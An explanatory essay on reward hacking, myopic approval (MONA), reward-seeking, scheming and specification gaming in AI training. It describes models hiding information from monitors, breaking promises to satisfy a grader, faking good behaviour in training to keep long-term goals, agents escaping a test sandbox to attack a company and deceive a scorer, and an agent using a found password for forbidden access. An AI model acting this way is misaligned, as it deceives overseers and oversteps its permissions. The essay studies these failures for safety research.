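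The researchers also varied the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the training optimised. In the example with 6 and 18 steps, an agent with no approval signal needs to look at least 6 steps ahead to see any reward, and 18 to see the reward for both boxes. Similarly, agents in the experiments hacked more at longer horizons. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, agents with short horizons became less competent, but a middle range of horizons still gave good behaviour. The safe range was wider when the agent had to use more boxes to block the camera. However, a developer would not normally know how long the shortest hack was, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

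Lindner told Filan that the noise had done much less harm than expected. But random errors are a fairly mild test. An overseer who consistently liked the first steps of a hack could do more harm, and Lindner considered this an open question.

### Approval that comes from results

In a third experiment, on loan decisions, ordinary training taught a model to hide information from a monitor and use it in a later step, while MONA did not. The researchers then changed how they computed the approval. After the agent's first step, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and its result became the approval for that step.

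The agent could no longer cooperate with its later self, and the optimisation was still myopic. But hacking returned, because the agent learned to write its first step to steer the frozen copy towards high-scoring decisions. Myopic optimisation therefore isn't enough to prevent hacking if the approval is based on results, even simulated ones.

Farquhar and colleagues list ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. The second is for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be to the agent, which allows more strategies. The next three are to hand the prediction to a more powerful forecaster, to simulate the rest of the task with the overseer in control, and to simulate it with the agent in control. If the overseer waits for the real results, MONA becomes ordinary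 reinforcement learning.

The real-consequence sense is therefore a matter of degree. Shah would relax the strict rule for an agent that uses a computer and let the overseer see the immediate effect of each action, to avoid silly mistakes.

Knowing more about the future doesn't always make approval safer. Filan pointed out that the danger comes from an overseer who correctly predicts that an action will lead to a high score but doesn't see how the agent will get it, because an overseer who doesn't foresee the score has no reason to reward the action for it, and one who understands the whole hack will reject it. Lindner thought that a person thinking through the consequences would rarely predict the score without understanding the hack, but agreed that this could happen with a prediction market, where people bet on future results.

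Judging with hindsight also has advantages. Farquhar and colleagues mention a proposal to show overseers the simulated results of following an AI's advice before they rate it. This could reduce flattery, because a pleasing answer may look worse once overseers see the results. MONA doesn't address flattery in a single answer, which is a single-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues still prefer foresight for future superhuman systems, and would use other methods against single-step hacks.

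Heath also tried to replace the ideal approval in the grid game with something closer to what a real overseer could provide. One trained classifier estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to hacking. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

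That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack. The result shows that replacing ideal approval with a learned version is difficult, but not whether the learned version would stay safe with more training.

### Hacks that remain and good moves that disappear

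MONA doesn't address single-step reward hacking. In the test-writing experiment, the agent sometimes wrote code that detected each test and returned the expected answer, like the patch that detected the test accounts. The penalty on long code removed the reward advantage of doing this, but that penalty isn't part of MONA.

A lot therefore depends on how much the agent can do in one step. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the model can't cause catastrophic harm or set up something that people can't undo. For a research task, this might mean judging an hour's work instead of a day's. Lindner also told Filan that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is already almost MONA, because people rate one response at a time.

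MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players and initially looked like a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance might not have approved it.

Filan, who follows computer Go, isn't convinced by the example. The commentators found the move unusual, but they seemed to understand it once they saw it. Filan thinks some of the openings that Go programs discovered are better examples, because their value becomes clear only after about ten more moves.

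The loss may be smaller than it first appears, since people can recognise many good ideas they wouldn't have had themselves. Lindner gives the example of research proposals, which are easier to judge than to invent. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert could expect after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert, assuming perfect optimisation. It can do better because at each step it chooses the action the expert's estimates rate highest, which may not be the one the expert would have taken. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought developers could usually detect and fix reward hacking in those systems.

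### The tampering argument in the maths paper

Uesato and colleagues had already reasoned this way in their 2022 paper on maths problems. They imagine an assistant that repeatedly serves the same users. If training rewards the users' total satisfaction, the assistant can gain by shifting them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action individually, a later change in their preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant might still change people's preferences, but training would no longer favour doing so. The alternative is to penalise tampering, which only works when people detect it.

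The argument works only if the rating of an action doesn't depend on the action's later effects and later ratings don't reinforce that action. Scoring every step doesn't guarantee either condition, as the test-writing experiment showed.

Uesato and colleagues' experiments tested the final-result sense instead. A line of arithmetic can't change a user's preferences or the answer key, so the model had nothing to tamper with, even when training treated each line as a separate episode. Uesato and colleagues describe this motivation for process-based feedback as "yet to be empirically validated". Their low trace errors are evidence about the quality of the reasoning, but testing the tampering argument requires a task in which an early action can change how later ones are scored.

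## Whether training on outcomes gives a system goals about outcomes

The tampering argument is about what training rewards. What the trained agent wants, if it wants anything, is a separate matter. An agent that is outcome-based in the learned-goal sense picks the action whose predicted future it ranks highest:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(\text{future}) \mid s, a\,]$$

Here $s$ is the present situation and $U$ is the agent's own ranking, which, unlike the reward $R$, nobody writes down.

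An agent can also score well by following a rule or imitating people. Suppose the payment agent always writes code that locks an account while a payment goes through, so that two payments can't change the balance at once. A rule-follower, an imitator and an outcome-based agent could all write this same code. Then the company moves to a database that makes the locks useless. The rule-follower keeps adding them. The imitator adds them if the engineers whose code it learned from would have done so. The outcome-based agent, if it understands the new database, stops adding them because they no longer prevent any payment errors.

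### Five steps from a checked answer to power

Worries about outcome-based training often rest on a chain of inferences that people seldom write out in full:

1. Developers train the model on answers that a program checks.
2. Therefore the model learns from consequences.
3. Therefore it wants outcomes.
4. Therefore it wants them over the long term.
5. Therefore it seeks power.

A model trained on checked answers learns from consequences in a weak sense, because the verifier's verdict comes after the answer, but it does so only as a student learns from marks. To learn from events in the world, it would need something like loss reward. The later steps of the argument don't strictly depend on this difference, though. A model might come to care about the future after training only on a verifier's verdicts, or it might learn only habits from a month of real losses.

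### Habits that scored well

Rewarding a model for outcomes does not by itself make it want them. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a description of the alternative, in which behaviour comes from cognitive patterns. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI that influences its actions, often only in certain contexts. One example is a robot's pattern of grabbing whatever looks like trash near the centre of its view. Selection during training strengthens or weakens the influence of such patterns. With enough of them, a robot could keep a room clean without representing a clean room as a goal.

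*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested whether reward for results simply strengthens habits. In its games, a key usually works, but sometimes the agent does better to switch to a hammer. In all six training set-ups, decisions in which the evidence conflicted with the habit moved towards the better choice, even though most rewarded games involved the key. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the data the models first learned from, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. Training closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When the switch was too rare in that data, training strengthened the habit.

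In one run, the probability of switching under one rule rose by 93 percentage points, even though the agent had never tried the hammer under that rule during training. The agent had apparently learned something more general than a list of separate habits. But that could be a general rule for behavior, such as "switch when the evidence is against the key", so the result doesn't establish that the agent ranks futures.

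### Many goals fit the same reward

Even when an agent clearly pursues something, the reward may not determine what it pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small neural networks to find an object, such as a red cross, in an 8-by-8 maze. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other move. If the red cross is the only object in the maze, an agent that seeks red crosses, one that seeks any cross and one that seeks anything red all earn the same reward.

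The researchers trained 108 agents, most of them on one object and then on another. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Then they gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the choice between objects $A$ and $B$ as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of 0 into 50% and a difference of 1 into about 73%. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent favoured in 89.7% of the remaining ones. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences in situations that their training had never covered.

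Those preferences depended on more than the latest reward. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Values learned in the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could substantially change the final preferences.

Developers also train language models in stages, so an early stage might influence the goals that a later one produces. But these preferences needn't involve foresight. A reflex to move towards crosses would give equally consistent scores. Also, no maze lasted more than 200 moves.

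### Training a character

A language model has learned from text by and about many kinds of people, so training might strengthen a character instead of a goal. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including one by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which models that learned a narrow kind of misbehaviour began to misbehave more widely. The models gave harmful advice, deceived people or sabotaged safety research. One explanation is that the narrow training selected a harmful persona, which then shaped behaviour in other areas.

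Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tried the reverse, replacing 5% of the data in a reinforcement-learning run with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the decline was statistically significant on 3.

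In a stricter test, the replacement conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Since the conversations didn't cover coding tests, a general change in character is a plausible explanation. The model could also have improved on many unrelated evaluations by becoming better at guessing what evaluators want.

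### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these possibilities apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests is reward hacking, but it isn't necessarily reward-seeking, because it could be skipping them out of habit.

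To measure reward-seeking, the researchers change a model's beliefs and check whether its behaviour changes. The model might disbelieve a prompt stating the grader's preference, or treat it as a test, so they instead train copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and forum threads. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, while in another's the preferences are reversed. The grader and users disagree in both sets because a helpful model might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

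Let $r_1$ be how often the code has double quotation marks in the copy that believes the grader prefers them, and $r_2$ how often it has them in the copy that believes users do. The measure is

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}$$

Each term is the log-odds of a rate, a scale that keeps rates near 0% or 100% comparable with those in the middle. A positive gap means the model's behavior favors the grader.

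Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three models they had trained, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right authority, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader over each of the other authorities grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

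Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The table shows the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference in log-odds |
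|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any of these documents, so the documents didn't create its dishonesty. They showed how much the dishonesty depended on beliefs about the grader. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. The difference between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

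The researchers also tested models that others had deliberately trained to reward hack. In OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference on one coding feature rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after. In another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

Højmark and colleagues attribute the wider misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues found to models treating the grader's approval as a target separate from the real task. The persona explanation attributes it to the model taking on a harmful character. These explanations could both be true. Inoculation prompting, a partial remedy, gives some evidence about the cause. It changes the training instructions so that the hack is closer to what the developers asked for. If the same hack earns the same reward but leads to less misbehaviour elsewhere when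 the model has permission, the reward alone can't explain that misbehaviour.

Reward-seeking may not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and didn't find the effect. The effect might depend on the amount or kind of training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* also describes current misbehaviour, such as hardcoding test cases and playing down problems, as still somewhat incoherent.

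A model that picks actions for the approval they will bring does have a goal about an outcome, but that outcome is approval, not the world target. The experiment on o3 doesn't establish how far into the future this goal extends. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a classic reward-seeker aims for high reward on the current episode, and several similar motivations are about as plausible but carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues' measure also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal.

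### How a trait can spread through training

Why would training favour reward-seeking over a habit that earns the same reward? *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches such questions with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its standard form, the change in a trait's average level is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

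For a model, $z$ can be the level of a trait in one of its answers, and $w$ can be how strongly training favours that answer. The selection term, on the left, is positive if training tends to favour answers with more of the trait. The transmission term, on the right, covers changes in the trait itself from one round to the next.

Suppose the payment agent makes ten attempts at a patch and four pass. Its reasoning mentions the grader in three of the four passing attempts and two of the six failing ones. If training kept only the passing attempts and changed nothing else, the share that mention the grader would rise from 50% to 75%. This would happen even if thinking about the grader hadn't helped any of them pass.

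*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tracked features of a model's internal activity through 20 steps of GRPO on grade-school maths problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated the direction in which selection would move it, but the size and course of the change varied between features. The equation accurately describes such changes after they happen, but it doesn't predict how the correlations will develop as the model learns.

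Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. If 1,000 training updates are spread over 100 environments, a habit that works in only one environment can benefit from about ten updates, while a strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all 1,000, provided the model uses it at all.

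*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at first, it dominates after training if the environments are varied enough. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. This is still a hypothesis about real systems, but it gives reason to doubt that more varied training will always remove an unwanted goal. Variety can break the habit of moving towards crosses, but it may not break the habit of finding out what the grader rewards, because that habit works in every environment.

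### How long the task, the credit and the goal last

Long-term goals involve three lengths of time that are easy to confuse: how long the task takes, the period over which training assigns credit, and the period the agent's goal covers. The payment agent might take an hour to write a patch. Under loss reward, training assigns credit for what happens over the following month, while under edit review credit stops at each edit. The agent's goal could end when the patch is finished or extend to the service's whole future. Shortening the credit period doesn't necessarily shorten the other two. Byrnes pointed out that an agent may also plan at length within a single step.

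Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), uses "incentivised episode" for the period that training directly pressures a model to care about. If training runs from January to July, this period can't exceed six months, because no update to the weights can depend on anything that happens after training ends, and it may be much shorter. The "intuitive episode" is the natural unit that developers have decided to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. Developers who assume that the two are the same may be wrong about what their training encourages.

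Carlsmith illustrates this with an agent that chooses once a day between 1 point for itself and 10 points for the next day's agent. If each day is an episode, an agent that maximizes reward within each episode would always take the point. Krueger and colleagues ran such a test in 2020. Simple agents trained with policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO, learned to take the point. But with some settings, agents trained with Q-learning cooperated almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored rewards from future days.

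Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how much reward follows each action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten cooperative days came after another cooperative day, but only two in ten selfish days did. Since cooperating adds 10 points to the next day's reward, cooperative days average 9 points. Selfish days average 3, with 2 coming from cooperation the day before and 1 from the selfish act. The algorithm learns to cooperate, although acting selfishly would earn more on any given day. So developers have to examine or test the training process itself to find out how far ahead its incentives extend.

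### Two routes to a goal beyond the episode

A model can develop a beyond-episode goal even if training never rewards anything beyond the episode. Carlsmith describes two routes, in which the goal appears either before training-gaming or because of it. Training-gaming means aiming to do well in training, here as a means to some later end. Carlsmith calls the model a schemer when that end involves power for itself or other AIs.

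On the more commonly discussed route, the long-term goal arises by itself. Goals don't have time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem might have the goal of getting the problem solved, and might still have it after the five minutes are up. A model may also measure time in tokens or simulated steps, which don't correspond neatly to calendar time. Or it may start with a mix of impulses and settle on a long-term goal when it reflects on them.

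Training somewhat discourages goals that extend beyond the episode. A model given five minutes to solve a problem gets no reward if it spends them writing a letter that urges future generations to solve it. Developers can also create choices that expose such a goal. Suppose an agent trained to collect gold coins can take 5 now, or take 3 now and receive 100 after the episode. An agent whose goal covers only the episode takes the 5, while one that aims to collect the most coins over all time takes the 3. The second agent gets 2 coins less reward, so training weakens its goal.

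This works less well once the agent understands that it is in training. Suppose it expects that taking the 3 coins will lead training to change its goal, and that keeping the goal is worth another 1,000 coins in the distant future. The agent then values taking the 5 at 1,005 and taking the 3 at 103, so it takes the 5, earns full reward and keeps its long-term goal. The example depends on the assumption that good performance protects the goal, which would need a separate defense.

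On the other route, training produces the long-term goal because that goal leads to training-gaming. Suppose an AI that helps with science develops a curiosity that is limited to the episode and sometimes lowers its reward. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, could remove the curiosity. It could also extend the curiosity into the far future, so that the AI does well in training to protect its chances of satisfying that curiosity later.

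Carlsmith doubts that small steps would find this solution, since each step would have to raise the reward, and making the curiosity last slightly longer might not lead to any scheming. Similarly, no tiny change to a man's brain would turn him from someone who wants to spend the evening with his family into someone devoted to the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule it out, because people have wrongly thought that small steps couldn't produce an eye. If small steps could find the solution, it would matter less that few goals lead to scheming, because training would select for those goals.

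### What longer episodes change

Training on month-long episodes rewards planning for the month. By Carlsmith's definition of an episode, it puts no direct pressure on a model to care about the month after, let alone the distant future. Training penalizes the model if it sacrifices reward this month for something later.

Even so, Carlsmith thinks that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. An agent that has practised predicting and planning for a month already has many of the habits of thought it would need to pursue a longer-term goal. Carlsmith also has the intuition, which he finds hard to justify, that an agent used to caring about the next year is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one used to caring about the next five minutes.

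Developers might also want an agent to have a long-term goal. Training an agent on thousands of year-long attempts to raise a company's profits would take too long, so the company could instead reward short stretches of work according to how much they seem likely to help profits later. This uses foresight approval to create a goal that extends beyond the period of credit. The agent might learn to care about later profits, or only about its assessors' opinions. Because the assessors can't see the later results, they may also not notice if the agent is pursuing profit in a way that will harm other people.

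### From long-term goals to power

Power is useful for many long-term goals, and writers on AI risk often infer that agents with such goals would seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

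A simple calculation separates these claims. Let $V$ be the value to the agent of what it could achieve with power over people, and $D$ the disvalue it places on their losing control. Let $p$ be its chance of success and $F$ its loss if it fails. Trying is better than not trying, by the agent's own ranking, if

$$p(V-D) - (1-p)F > 0$$

If power is useful, $V$ is positive, but that alone doesn't mean the agent will try to take it. If $V$ is 100 and $D$ is 1,000, the agent won't try even if success is certain. If $D$ is instead 10, $F$ is 20 and the chance of success is one half, the left side is 35 and the agent will try. Thorstad therefore asks for evidence that agents will either care far too little about human disempowerment or value their other goals so highly that these outweigh it. A goal about all future time makes the second condition easier to meet, because $V$ can grow with the time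 horizon.

Thorstad argues that a slightly wrong goal isn't enough for catastrophe. An AI that values people drinking green tea a little too much is misaligned, but it is unlikely to conquer the world as a result. Thorstad also finds the usual examples of misplaced goals unconvincing, such as an agent trained to open chests that learned to collect keys, because they tend to involve very simple systems. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer quickly and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Theorems about power-seeking show that, in some sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open, but Thorstad argues that they don't establish the claim about catastrophe.

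The experiment on o3 gives one reason to doubt the evidence from GPT-4o's answers, which is that a model can understand what people want and still act on something else. In one attempt, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentioned that leadership treated a broken commitment as a serious failure, but the model broke the promise anyway. Moral understanding makes it easier for a model to have good goals but doesn't ensure it. Still, breaking a promise about an editing tool is very far from disempowering humanity, so the experiment doesn't supply the evidence Thorstad asks for.

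An agent might also seek power without a long-term goal. Carlsmith notes that if episodes last a month, a model that wants only reward within the episode has an incentive to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process, as long as the attempt would bring it more reward within the month. Apollo Research's *science of scheming* argues that long tasks can reinforce power-seeking directly. A research agent is more likely to produce results that earn reward if it has more computing power or successfully manipulates the people or agents around it. Training could therefore teach an agent to gather resources as a habit, though it would take a further argument to show that this habit leads to the degree of power Thorstad has in mind.

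## How mixing the senses distorts claims about specification gaming

An agent that gathers extra computing power because this helped it in training may still do its task exactly as its designer wanted. Specification gaming is a different failure, and Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind gave the usual definition of it in 2020. Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026) explains that an agent games a specification when it meets the stated criterion to the letter without achieving the result its designer intended. In one of DeepMind's examples, an agent was supposed to stack one block on another, and its reward depended on the height of one part of the first block. The agent flipped that block over, which raised the part without stacking anything.

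The definition uses "outcome" in the world-target sense, because the result that matters is the one the designer intended. The raised block is also an outcome in the everyday sense, and the agent achieved it. So anyone who takes "outcome" to mean whatever the reward measures would have to conclude that the agent did well.

Exame adds that the term doesn't imply any human-like intention to cheat. The definition is therefore broad enough to include a faulty patch that the payment agent tried to write correctly, if the patch passes only because no test sends two payments at once.

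Wang and colleagues cite a stricter formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which optimising a proxy is reward hacking only if it lowers the expected value of the true goal. Suppose training raises the share of patches that pass the tests from 40% to 80%, and the share of sound patches from 30% to 50%. Faulty patches that pass have risen from 10% to 30%, so cases that fit DeepMind's definition have tripled. But the agent is also better at its job, so this isn't reward hacking under the stricter definition.

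Both definitions compare a score with what the designer wanted, regardless of whether the score covers the steps, is computed by a program, or comes from later events.

### Opposite explanations of the same failure

Some people blame gaming on outcome-based objectives, while others blame it on objectives that aren't outcome-based. Both can be right.

People who blame outcomes for specification gaming usually mean outcomes in the final-result sense. If the reward depends only on the finished patch, training reinforces every way of producing a passing patch, including ways that nobody foresaw or would have approved. Training an agent to imitate engineers' edits has less of this problem, because it doesn't favour code that recognises the test accounts unless the engineers wrote such code.

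The opposite view uses the world-target sense. Gaming requires a difference between what the objective rewards and what the designer wants. If the objective were for the payments to actually arrive, an agent could satisfy it only by making them arrive. This is true almost by definition, but it has limited practical use because almost every reward is an indicator of the outcome.

Test reward has both properties that these people object to. It scores only the end product, and it scores test results instead of payments. Two engineers could therefore disagree about the same failure. One might call the reward too outcome-based and suggest having a reviewer score each edit. The other might call it not outcome-based enough and suggest improving the tests or counting the lost payments.

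The remedy that works depends on the fault. A reviewer would probably notice a list of test accounts in the code, and tests with new account numbers would also catch it. But a reviewer who has never thought about simultaneous payments may approve every edit in a patch that mishandles them. A test that sends two payments at once would catch that fault.

The confusion does harm when someone uses both senses in one argument. For example, someone might argue that outcome-based rewards cause gaming, that loss reward is more outcome-based than test reward, and that loss reward will therefore cause more gaming. The first premise uses the final-result sense, in which both rewards are equally outcome-based. The second is true only in the real-consequence sense, or in the looser sense that a count of missing payments is closer to the world target. Loss reward creates new opportunities for gaming, such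 as delaying ledger entries, but calling it "more outcome-based" doesn't show that these are worse than the ones it removes.

A well-known case also shows that scoring only the final result sometimes helps. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared, and it never finished the race. A reward based only on finishing position would have given the agent nothing for circling.

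### Errors that a program check removes

The claim that a verifiable reward leaves nothing to game makes most sense as a comparison with learned reward models. Wang and colleagues note that a learned model can give an answer a higher score for being long, flattering or neatly formatted, and training then produces more answers like that. Code that returns the wrong balance fails a test suite regardless of its length, tone or formatting.

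A small calculation shows what the program check fixes. Let $W(y)$ be 1 if patch $y$ does what the company wants and 0 if it doesn't, and let $C(y)$ be 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Suppose a learned model predicts the test result as $\hat C(y)$. If training uses this prediction as the reward, its total error is

$$\hat C(y) - W(y) = \big[\hat C(y) - C(y)\big] + \big[C(y) - W(y)\big]$$

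Running the tests removes the prediction error, $\hat C - C$, but does not change $C - W$, the gap between the tests and the target. For the patch that recognises the test accounts, $C$ is 1 and $W$ is 0, so the reward is as wrong as it can be even though the prediction error is zero.

In their 2026 paper on VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues call verifier rewards "trustworthy but too sparse to teach the reasoning process", but later concede that "training can reinforce shortcuts that preserve accuracy without improving the reasoning process". These statements are compatible if "trustworthy" means only that the verdict on a maths answer is correct. But a reader could easily take it to mean that the reward is safe to optimise, which the concession rules out. The concession also covers only shortcuts to correct answers, while in coding a check can accept wrong answers too. More directly, Wang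 and colleagues report that RLVR is "often assumed to be robust against reward hacking" and reject the assumption because checks are narrow.

The gap matters most when no honest answer can pass. Suppose an agent's attempt is sound with probability $s$ and is an exploit that passes with probability $h$. The share of passing attempts that are exploits is

$$\frac{h}{s+h}$$

With $s$ at 0.3 and $h$ at 0.01, the share is about 3%. If the task is impossible, $s$ is 0 and the share is 100%, however rare the exploit, so training gives positive reward only for gaming.

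An incident in July 2026 drew attention to the tasks that developers use in RLVR. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that many RLVR tasks seemed to be malformed or impossible, so they mainly trained models to try cheating.

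Anthropic researchers then deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on many benchmarks. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to go along with such requests by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. The damage extended beyond the faulty tasks because the model had apparently learned a way of behaving whenever a grader was present. Grading the next task correctly wouldn't necessarily undo that.

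### Scoring steps and withholding consequences

The case for using process supervision to prevent gaming is intuitive. An agent that rewrites a test has to do so in some step, and a reviewer who reads every step can penalise that one, even if the final result looks perfect.

Whether this works depends on what training does with the penalty. Let $g$ be the extra reward that the agent gets later because it rewrote the test, and $f$ the amount by which the reviewer marks down the rewriting. If "process supervision" means scoring each step and adding up all the rewards, gaming still pays whenever

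$$g > f$$

If it means withholding consequences, as in MONA, $g$ doesn't count towards the step that rewrote the test, so any positive $f$ discourages that step. With $g$ at 0.5 and $f$ at 0.1, training would reinforce the rewriting under the first meaning and discourage it under the second. This is also why step scores alone didn't stop the agent that wrote ten copies of a trivial test.

If the reviewer mistakes the rewritten test for an improvement, $f$ is negative and both methods reinforce it.

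Step scores can also be gamed. VeriGate's small comparison model, for example, learned to write tidy steps that led to wrong answers. Agrawal and colleagues found that their step-scoring model separated right from wrong solutions reasonably well on a standard set of maths problems, but much less well on harder sets, where it gave many correct solutions low scores. VeriGate falls back on these scores mostly for hard problems, where they are likely to be least accurate.

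Agrawal and colleagues have a partial defence because VeriGate only compares scores within a group of attempts. They prove that if a habit raises all the scores in the group by the same amount, or multiplies them all by the same positive number, training gets no signal to reinforce it. For simplicity, suppose three attempts have one score each: 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If all three adopt a numbered layout that adds 0.3, each stays as far from the average as before. But if only the middle attempt adopts it, that attempt's score rises to 0.7 and the average to 0.5. The attempt was level with the average and is now 0.2 above it, so training reinforces the layout. The proof therefore doesn't cover a habit that is just starting to spread.

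Withholding consequences leaves other ways to game the specification, such as writing code that recognises the tests in a single step, or taking a step that only looks good to the reviewer.

### Five cases, classified by sense

The table classifies five cases by what the designer got and how the score worked. The last case assumes test reward.

| Case | Did the designer get the intended result? | Does the score cover only the end product? | Does a program check a final answer? | Does the score depend on what happened after the action? |
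|---|---|---|---|---|
| A racing boat circles for points | No, it never finishes the race | No, points come throughout | No, the game counts hits | Yes, within the game |
| A program returns hard-coded test answers | No, it fails on other inputs | Yes | Yes | No |
| A maths solution reaches the correct answer by wrong steps | Yes if only the answer matters, no if the explanation does too | Yes | Yes | No |
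| A cleaning robot blocks its camera to see no mess | No, the mess is still there | No, reward comes throughout | No, a program reads the camera | Yes, but the action also changed the reading |
| An agent makes a real repair by forbidden means | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No |

The three columns on the right don't identify gaming, because the boat and the program with hard-coded answers are both clear cases of it but have opposite entries in all three. The learned-goal sense has no column because each behaviour could come from a simple habit or from a goal about future states.

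Whether the designer got the intended result is a much better guide. It also explains why people disagree about correct answers with nonsensical working, such as the face-mask solution. That solution satisfies someone who wants only the number of masks, but not a teacher who wants an explanation to show a class. When Wang and colleagues classify correct answers with fabricated reasoning as reward hacking, they assume the designer also wanted sound reasoning.

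### A real repair by forbidden means

Suppose the payment company tells its agent to work on a copy of the service and not to look at customers' records. The agent finds an administrator's password in a settings file, logs in to the live service and reads the records of the missing payments. It uses them to find the fault and writes a patch that fixes it. Every test passes, and no payments go missing in the following month.

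If the world target is only that no payment is lost, the agent has met it, so by DeepMind's definition it hasn't gamed the specification. Yet many people would call this cheating, and some organisations that measure cheating use definitions that would include it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of an evaluation or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Under this definition, a model can cheat even if its result is correct. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". This also covers the repair, because the company intended the agent to leave the records alone.

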